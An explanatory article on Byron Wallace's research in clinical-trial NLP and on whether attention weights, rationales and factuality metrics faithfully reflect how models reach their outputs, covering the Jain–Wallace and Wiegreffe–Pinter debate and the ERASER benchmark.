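# Byron Wallace on whether attention and other model explanations are faithful

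## Wallace's work in medicine and the meaning of a faithful explanation

Byron Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing concerned with text, and mostly on medical software that finds, sorts and summarizes reports of clinical trials. He also studies explanations of what such software does. A neural network's label for a document does not come with reasons, so researchers have proposed inspecting other things, such as the weights inside the network or a passage picked out of the text. An explanation of this kind is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that one popular choice, the network's attention weights, is an unreliable guide to why it made a prediction.

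Wallace received his PhD in 2012 from Tufts University, where Carla Brodley advised him. He was a research assistant professor at Brown University when the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin hired him for fall 2014, and he moved to Northeastern University in 2016. Geary's profile for Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, *How a Data Science Professor May Help Your Doctor*, dates his move to Northeastern to 2013. But the university's *Meet some of Northeastern’s newest faculty for 2016-17* lists him among the new assistant professors, and a CHIP talk notice, *BCH AI and Machine Learning Working Group Journal Club*, places him in Texas from 2014 to 2016. Khoury College now lists him as professor, director of the bachelor's program in artificial intelligence and senior advisor for AI research.

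### Software for reading clinical trials

In evidence-based medicine, doctors base treatment on all the relevant research. They rely mainly on systematic reviews, in which a team searches for every trial on a question, judges each one and combines the results. The volume of research makes this difficult. Researchers wrote up about 100 randomized trials a day in 2015, according to *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), which Wallace co-wrote. *Faster title and abstract screening?* notes that a review team may go through thousands of search results, less than 1% of which belong in the review. Wallace told Geary that doctors are best able to interpret the evidence, but "they don't have the time or means to process vast amounts of data."

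His early systems helped reviewers screen the search results. In *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews*, Wallace, Trikalinos and colleagues (2010) had reviewers interactively train a set of classifiers to separate relevant records from irrelevant ones. Wallace also built abstrackr, a web program for this kind of screening. RobotReviewer works on the full text of a trial report, extracting key data and rating the risk of bias, the chance that flaws in the trial's conduct distorted its result.

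Other projects supplied data for training and testing such systems. EBM-NLP, the corpus from the 2018 paper, contains about 5,000 trial abstracts in which annotators marked the patients, treatments, comparators and outcomes. Lehman, Barzilay and Wallace introduced Evidence Inference in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019). It pairs more than 10,000 prompts with full trial reports. Each prompt names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and the system must infer what the trial found. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the dataset by 25%. Trialstreamer (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) is a database of trial reports that updates automatically.

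Several of these tools return a piece of the source text along with their answer. In Evidence Inference, finding the supporting evidence is part of the task. RobotReviewer shows sentences from the article next to each rating, and in the workflow of *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, a human reviewer then accepts or changes the rating. Users have good reason to check these sentences, since *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* reports that RobotReviewer agreed with human raters 65% of the time on average, ranging from 39% to 91% across types of bias, while human raters agreed with each other 79% of the time.

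It is less clear how much time this saves. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of the field, cites a test on 52 trials in which RobotReviewer cut the average assessment time from 824 seconds to 755. It also cites a review in which the time per study fell from 5,340 seconds to 495, but in that review people assessed seven kinds of bias and the software assessed only four.

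A reviewer who checks a rating this way needs a sentence that bears on the rating, whether or not that sentence caused it. If RobotReviewer rates a trial as well blinded and displays the line where the investigators describe the blinding, the reviewer can confirm the rating even if the software based it on something else. Someone who wants to know when the software will go wrong also needs to know what caused the rating.

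### Training a classifier on human reasons

People who assess risk of bias record the sentences that support their judgments. Each of these sentences is a rationale, a piece of the input text offered as the reason for a decision. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) used these records as training data in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. The articles in their data averaged about 300 sentences, so a single label on a whole article gives little information about which sentences matter.

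Their network learns in two stages. It begins with single sentences, estimating for each one the probability that it is a rationale for a positive label, a rationale for a negative label, or neither. It then represents the whole document as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$, where the weight is the larger of the two rationale probabilities:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{doc}} = \sum_j \max(p_j^{\text{pos}},\, p_j^{\text{neg}})\; \mathbf{x}_j$$

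A final layer classifies the document from this sum. Neutral sentences get small weights and mostly drop out.

The human rationales helped the classifier, which beat every baseline on all five datasets, four on risk of bias and one of movie reviews. It reached 77.4% accuracy in judging whether a trial had assigned patients to treatments at random, compared with 74.1% for a similar network that learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone and 76.2% for the best earlier system. On movie reviews, the three figures were 90.4%, 86.7% and 88.9%.

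Zhang and colleagues also wrote that their model "naturally provides explanations", since by construction it relies most on the sentences with the highest weights. This claim is too strong. The final layer computes a score for each class as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{doc}}$, so sentence $j$ adds its weight multiplied by $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$, and a heavily weighted sentence can still add very little if $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$ is small. They support the claim with a handful of examples, such as "The study was performed double blind" for a trial at low risk of bias. The examples look right, but the paper reports no experiment that removes such sentences to see whether the rating changes. Three years later, Jain and Wallace conceded in a footnote that one of them had presented supervised attention as a source of interpretability, and they cited this paper.

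### Attention weights and feature importance

In the networks that Jain and Wallace studied, an encoder turns an input of $T$ words into $T$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, each a list of numbers for one position in the text. A similarity function $\phi$ compares every hidden state with a query $Q$, which in question answering represents the question, and produces one score per word. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

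$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\phi(h_t, Q))}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(\phi(h_j, Q))}$$

The network then adds up the hidden states in proportion to these weights and makes its prediction $\hat{y}$ from the result:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for learned parameters and $\sigma$ for a function that turns the output into probabilities. One common choice of $\phi$ is the dot product of $h_t$ and $Q$ divided by the square root of their dimension. Another passes $h_t$ and $Q$ through a small learned layer.

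The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies a hidden state, which in a recurrent encoder also carries information from the surrounding words. It therefore doesn't necessarily measure how much credit the word at position $t$ deserves. The weights look like shares of credit because they are non-negative and sum to one, and a heatmap reinforces this impression by shading each word by its weight.

Feature importance comes at the question from the output side: how much does the prediction depend on this word? The gradient measure takes the size of the derivative of $\hat{y}$ with respect to the input at position $t$, which gives the effect of a very small change there. Leave-one-out importance deletes the word, runs the model again and records how far the output moved:

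$$\Delta \hat{y}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| \hat{y}_i(x_{-t}) - \hat{y}_i(x) \right|$$

In this formula, $x_{-t}$ is the input without word $t$, and the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels, the result is the change in either label's probability. Jain and Wallace accept that neither measure is enough to interpret a network. They argue for using them because each has a definite meaning, which nobody had established for attention weights.

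### One clinical note, two kinds of explanation

One task in *Attention is not Explanation* uses discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records. The model has to predict whether a summary carries the diagnostic code for diabetes. The summaries average nearly 1,900 words, so a doctor who wants to check a prediction would welcome a heatmap.

In an invented example, a patient's summary lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, and ends with an appointment at the podiatry clinic. The model puts the probability of diabetes at 0.95, and the heatmap shades "metformin" darkest. Doctors would find this explanation convincing, which makes it plausible. But deleting "metformin" and rerunning the model lowers the probability only to 0.94, while deleting "podiatry" instead lowers it to 0.40. The heatmap is unfaithful because the word it shades darkest barely affects the prediction.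 In the hospital that supplied the training data, most patients with a podiatry appointment had diabetes, and the model learned that association.

The doctor would have found an explanation that pointed to "podiatry" odd, but it would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the model may fail at a hospital where podiatrists see everybody. The deletion test can also miss what a model relies on. If the summary mentions metformin twice, removing either mention may change nothing even though the model relies on the drug.

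Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Training pushes it toward sentences that people would accept, but nothing ties those sentences to what the model did. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", because the reader has no cue to distrust it and an explanation's faithfulness can have legal consequences. The distinction also applies to rationales, and ERASER, a benchmark Wallace co-wrote, includes tests of whether a model's output depends on the rationale it gives.

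Wallace has linked model explanations to safety in health care. If people are going to use language models there, he said in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, "we probably need to improve the methods that we have for interpreting them."

### Factual consistency is a separate matter

If a language model summarizes the same discharge note and writes that the patient has type 1 diabetes when the note lists type 2, the summary lacks factual consistency, which is agreement between a generated text and its source document. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing how the model works internally. Even a perfectly accurate summary is no evidence about how the model produced it. Researchers who work on summarization often call an accurate summary "faithful" as well, which causes confusion.

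Checking consistency by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic metrics that score a summary against its source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested six of them in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. QuestEval uses question answering, and SummaC-Conv uses a model of whether one text follows from another. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialized scoring models, and ChatGPT-DA is a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a score.

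They first tested how well surface features alone could predict human consistency labels. They trained a small classifier on properties such as the overlap of word pairs, the share of new words in the summary and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics did best on the easy cases and worse on the hard ones, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped the most. That fits the suspicion that the metrics rely on surface cues. Some of the drop may instead come from annotation errors, since summaries that the human annotators mislabeled would also tend to land in the hard group.

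The next experiment used pairs from GenAudit, a dataset Wallace helped build, in which annotators had corrected inconsistent summaries with minimal edits. Ramprasad and Wallace compared how metric scores changed after these corrections and after harmless rewrites by a GPT-4 model, such as paraphrases, swapped synonyms and reordered sentences. A sound metric's score should rise after a correction but not after a harmless rewrite. QuestEval scores showed no meaningful gain from corrections. Scores on four of the other five metrics rose sharply when the rewrite only appended an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place. Only ChatGPT-DA consistently distinguished corrections from harmless rewrites.

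The metrics were also easy to game. On SummaC-Conv and the three specialized models, the phrase "the document discusses" alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries. Adding stock phrases like this to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the facts did. In one example, chosen for effect, a false-looking claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck. The gains were often larger than those from replacing a small summarizing model with a much larger one, which is a problem for anyone who ranks models by these scores.

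One could object that no real summary ends in such a phrase, so the metrics were never meant to handle it. Ramprasad and Wallace answer that people present these metrics as suitable for any document and any summary. Their reply is fair, but it applies more to deliberate manipulation than to everyday use.

ChatGPT-DA barely responded to the phrases, but it was less reliable when a source contradicted what GPT had presumably learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with altered Wikipedia articles. GPT scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with ordinary articles and in about 3% with altered ones, where the unsupported summary happened to be true of the real world. That share is still small, but a trial report that overturns accepted practice is the same kind of source. Little of the test material was medical, apart from a set of clinical visit notes,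 so how the metrics behave on summaries of trials must largely be inferred.

A summary can also mislead by agreeing with a misleading source. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Wallace, gave 22 language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, 30 cancer-trial abstracts, each in a version with spin (wording that oversells a treatment) and a version without. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by an average of 3.38 points on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 0.71 for human experts. The models could often detect spin when asked (67% accuracy on average), but it still carried over into their plain-language summaries. Prompting them to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect to 1.14 points.

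## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Jain and Wallace presented *Attention is not Explanation* at a computational linguistics conference in Minneapolis in June 2019. By then, many papers used attention heatmaps to show what a network was doing, but as far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested whether they did. They argued that an explanation must be faithful, and that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with measures of feature importance, and different weights should change the prediction. For networks that read text in sequence, the weights mostly failed both tests.

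Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative movie review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The network puts the probability that the review is positive at 0.01, and the attention heatmap shades "waste" darkest. When they replaced the attention weights with ones concentrated on "was" and left the rest of the network unchanged, the output was still 0.01. A reader would attribute the prediction to "waste" from the first heatmap and to "was" from the second, and Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible. The original weights had a correlation of only 0.29 with gradient importance, and shuffling them at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

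### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers accept a plausible reconstruction, like the story a person tells afterwards to justify a decision. By that standard, a second heatmap doesn't make the first one false, and the right test is to ask people what they think of the heatmaps. Jain and Wallace did not do this.

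Jain answered an early version of this criticism in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe summarize in the slides of a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). He conceded that he and Wallace had assumed faithfulness was necessary without making this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that under the stricter meaning it makes sense to ask whether other weights would give the same prediction, so this part of the dispute was largely about definitions.

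### Agreement with feature importance

Jain and Wallace used seven classification tasks: sentiment in two sets of movie reviews, drug reactions in tweets, hockey versus baseball posts, world versus business news, and diabetes and type of anemia in hospital records. They also used question answering on CNN articles and three sets of short artificial stories (bAbI), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

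Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can reflect the whole text. For contrast they used an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. The difference matters for the gradient. With two labels, and with the attention weights held fixed as Jain and Wallace held them, the effect of word $t$ on the output is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

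In the averaging encoder, $h_s$ depends only on word $s$, so only the $s = t$ term remains, and the word's own attention weight multiplies its gradient. Some agreement between attention weights and gradients therefore follows from the arithmetic. In a BiLSTM, the sum mixes the weights of all positions.

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 0.29 in the movie review means that, ties aside, attention and gradients ordered about 65% of word pairs the same way. For the BiLSTM, the mean correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 on one class of the sports posts to 0.47 on the negative class of the diabetes task. For the averaging encoder, it ranged from 0.48 on CNN articles to 0.84 on one of the bAbI tasks. The BiLSTM's mean correlations with leave-one-out importance were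 similar to those with gradients, ranging from 0.05 to 0.44.

A long document has many irrelevant words, and their more or less random ranking could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but such noise should also hurt the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, the correlation between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either, except on SNLI. They also admit that attention might match importance on the top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heatmap, and that it is subjective how strong the correlation should be. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and did not contest it.

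Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the input words and asked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the output. In trained classifiers, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted label changed. Removing the largest weight usually left it unchanged. They then removed weights one after another until the label changed. In every model with an encoder, ordering the removals by gradient took fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as ordering them by attention did.

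When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with the averaging encoder and their suspicion that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. In the movie review, the hidden state at "was" may already contain much of the information from "waste".

### Different weights, same prediction

If attention weights explain a prediction, replacing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each input's attention weights 100 times, without changing the hidden states, and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases the change was small even though one word had originally had a large weight.

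They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. For one alternative $\tilde{\alpha}$, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| \hat{y}_i(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}_i(\alpha) \right| \le \epsilon$$

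The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum.

The diabetes task was an exception. Unlike the invented model in the metformin example, the real one behaved much as a doctor would hope. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these notes are very strong signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the weights shift to other words.

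Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to these experiments. First, attention weights are not a free-standing part of the network. The network computes them with parameters that it learned together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace cut that link by inserting weights from outside, separately for each input. They never showed that any trained network would produce such weights. Second, attention offers *an* explanation and not *the* explanation, so finding another one proves little. A two-label classifier reduces the whole text to one number:

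$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

An average IMDb movie review has 179 words, so there are 179 attention weights to adjust and only one number, the prediction, to preserve. Other sets of weights that give the same prediction therefore probably exist. How much they differ from the original is still informative, because a very different set works only if other positions push the output in the same direction.

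Jain and Wallace acknowledge some of these limitations. They say that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substituted weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, in which case they think the model should highlight all of them. They also tested only a few kinds of attention and no tasks that generate text, such as translation. In the blog post, Jain agreed that the attention layer is a better unit of study than a single heatmap, but asked why papers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which one the model used, which is what people look at a heatmap to find out.

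### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests and ran them on six of the classification tasks. They first checked whether the network needs attention at all by fixing all the weights to be equal. Scores on the two news tasks (AG News and the sports posts) barely changed. They dropped those tasks, since there is no point in reading an explanation into attention the network doesn't need. They kept SST, a set of sentences from movie reviews, as a borderline case.

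Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to see how much the weights vary between runs. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied a great deal on negative diabetes cases, which makes the divergence that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. This variation is also a problem for anyone relying on the heatmap, because the heatmap would depend on the random starting values. Jain and Wiegreffe later suggested high variation between runs as a possible reason not to treat attention as faithful.

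They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the BiLSTM's weights mark useful words, the simpler network should do better with them than with equal weights or weights it learns itself. It did better with them on all four remaining tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
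|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| Sports posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

The adversary in the last column comes from their fourth test, which repairs the flaw they saw in Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete second network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while moving its attention away, using the loss

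$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the same measure of change in the output as in the search above, KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes them apart. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a network with an average divergence above 0.4 and an F1 score about equal to the original's. Larger divergences lowered the score only a little on IMDb, where a network with a divergence of 0.615 still scored 0.905. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 brought the score down to 0.690. Jain and Wallace's separate search on each input had reached much larger divergences for the same change in predictions, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say considerably exaggerates how easily attention can be manipulated.

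They emphasize that the adversaries' weights worked poorly in the simple network on every task except anemia, and conclude that attention weights from ordinary training carry real information about which words matter. The evidence supports that, but a word can be useful for the task without being the word this particular BiLSTM relied on. The IMDb adversary also helps Jain and Wallace's case. It classified reviews as well as the original did (0.905), yet the simple network did worse with its weights than with equal weights (0.700 against 0.863). A network can therefore predict well while its heatmap highlights unhelpful words. This network's training pushed it to do so, and the experiment doesn't show how often it happens without such training.

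Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded the main point about faithfulness. They confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". But they rejected the general claim in Jain and Wallace's title.

### Attention over clinical notes

The question is harder to dismiss for hospital records than for the news tasks, where the network hardly needs attention. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on notes from intensive care and from hip and knee surgery. The networks predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, 25 types of acute condition, and complications after each kind of surgery.

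Attention improved the LSTM by about 10 points of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For one-year mortality, for example, AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.83. A plain logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82, so attention mostly made the LSTM competitive with a much simpler model. The weights still failed as explanations, because their mean correlation with gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, and in a large majority of cases very different weights left the prediction unchanged.

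Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights with ones from the logistic regression, which gives each word a coefficient for how strongly it predicts the outcome. When they did this after training, AUC fell by at most 0.05, and for knee surgery it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. When they trained the network with these weights from the start, it did about as well as with learned attention. The surgery results are uncertain because the test sets contain only 48 knee and 75 hip patients with complications. Even so, the results suggest that the network benefits from some emphasis on relevant words and that the learned weights are one of several sets that would work, though a doctor reading the heatmap would see only the learned set.

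### From heatmaps to attention heads

Jain and Wiegreffe gave their joint talk, without Wallace, in December 2023. They agreed that both searches had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that people must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They concluded that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that there is no single answer for all models and datasets. They also said there is no ground truth to test against, so researchers have to argue for whatever properties they demand of an explanation. Papers published before the talk had also reported differences between tasks. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, acted like a simple gate and did not explain the model's reasoning.

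By 2023 the networks had changed too. Those in the 2019 dispute had a single set of attention weights per input. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights for every position. Jain and Wiegreffe give the example of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, which has 40 layers of 40 heads and so produces 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They no longer consider attention very useful for explaining single predictions, but they think it still matters for understanding how transformers work in general.

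Later experiments on language models mostly fit this view. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) got around the missing ground truth by giving models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. If a passage places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara and the model answers "Ankara", the answer came from the passage, and a good explanation should highlight it. Ordinary attention highlights had poor accuracy in most of the scenarios tested. A method built on the attention heads that matter most for using the passage did best, though it too got worse as the text grew longer.

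In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation in small language models by 16–24%. They found no effect on two models and mixed effects on a third that averaged out to about zero. A fourth did somewhat worse, though on little data. Dangal and Shakya infer that these words contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because Dangal and Shakya altered the weights of trained networks without retraining them.

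Another approach is to intervene on a whole head, including the information it passes on, and see what the model can no longer do. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the rise of this method partly to the 2019 dispute. Wallace has worked on it with David Bau, also at Northeastern. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a team led by Sheridan Feucht that included Wallace and Bau studied how language models copy text (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had found heads that copy one token at a time. Feucht's team looked for heads that copy a whole word, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

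To find these heads, they wrote a prompt that repeats a string of random tokens ending in such a word, and cut off the second copy just after the word's first token. They made a corrupted version by replacing the first copy with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy from. Then they took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the word starts again, and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. If this made "ax" more likely as the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They found the token-copying heads with a similar test that used random tokens and measured only the next one.

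They then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average values. Without the word-copying heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it failed at copying nonsense but could still translate, and when asked to repeat a sentence it began to paraphrase. It could still copy ordinary English words with either kind disabled, since both kinds can copy them. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear when the token-copying heads were disabled.

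Feucht and colleagues also inserted the word-copying heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese, which suggests that these heads carry meaning separately from language.

This work still uses attention weights. Token-copying heads tend to attend to the token they are about to copy, and word-copying heads to the end of the word. After Feucht and colleagues adjusted the weights for the size of the vectors they multiply, the correlation between a head's attention pattern and its measured effect in Llama-2-7b was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for word copying. So the pattern is a fair clue to what a head does, and the researchers check it with the intervention. But this explains an ability a model shows across many prompts, whereas the 2019 heatmaps were supposed to explain why a network gave one patient's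 note a particular label.

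## How to measure the faithfulness of rationales and build it into a model

Like a heatmap, a rationale explains a single prediction, but it is easier to test because it is a definite piece of text that a researcher can remove before running the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, including Wallace, built a benchmark around this test in *ERASER* (2019). They wanted a common standard because researchers had been using different datasets and measures, which made results hard to compare.

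ERASER has seven datasets in which people marked rationales. Evidence Inference has the longest texts, averaging nearly 4,800 tokens. BoolQ has yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, MultiRC has proposed answers to questions about a passage, and FEVER has claims that a source supports or refutes. The others are movie reviews, multiple-choice common-sense questions (CoS-E), and SNLI sentence pairs with marked words (e-SNLI), which average 16 tokens.

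Some of ERASER's measures assess plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. One divides the number of words the two share by the number that appear in either, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. Another computes an F1 score over individual words. For methods that score every word, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the words that people marked rank near the top. The human rationales are not the only possible ones. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where the team checked it.

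### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues take the class $j$ that the model predicts for the full text $x$ and track its probability $m(x)_j$ as they remove the rationale $r$ or everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It should have low sufficiency, because the model stays confident with the rationale alone. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the rationale suffices.

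Suppose a movie review reads, "A moving, beautifully acted film. I saw it on Sunday with my sister. 9/10," and a model predicts with probability 0.96 that the review is positive. Annotators marked "moving, beautifully acted", and the model's rationale consists of the same words.

| Rationale (invented numbers) | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
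|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving, beautifully acted" | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| "9/10" | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The model's rationale gets a perfect score for agreement with people but does badly on both tests of faithfulness. The model mostly relies on the rating at the end.

DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance using attention weights, gradients and LIME, a method that reruns the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in each ranking and averaged the resulting changes in the model's output. They used a random ranking as the baseline.

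| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | Compr., attention | Compr., gradients | Compr., LIME | Compr., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | -0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | -0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
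| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. On FEVER it was barely better than random. The contrast is largest on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, but the networks on those datasets performed poorly (F1 of 0.43 and 0.47), so their confidence may not have depended much on any particular words. LIME's good results also call for some caution, because it finds important words by altering the text and rerunning the model, which is close to what the test does.

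### Deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs

A review with half its words missing is unlike anything in a typical training set. Critics of erasure tests had argued that a fall in confidence might therefore come from the unusual input and not from the missing information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak, because removing the words did cause the change for a particular trained model. They object instead that a model's response to unusual inputs depends on things like its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. For example, if a model is trained to classify single words and the test replaces each word with a mask symbol, every score depends on the model's output for a symbol that wasn't in its training data.

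Their remedy is to add a copy of each training text to the training data, with the same label but most of the words randomly removed. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but the faithfulness scores changed a lot. To find good rationales, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best-scoring one. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of these rationales was 55.8 points (out of 100) for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, sufficiency worsened from -1.5 to 15.4. Scores from ordinary models can make rationales look much better than they would if the model had been trained on incomplete texts.

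The scores can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because complete texts, rationales, and the texts left after removing rationales all look different from one another, so a model can treat each kind differently.

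Retraining on text with missing words has since become part of building some models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning with masked text, because masked language models usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while an erasure test may mask any share. It also includes a statistical check that the masked inputs now resemble the training data.

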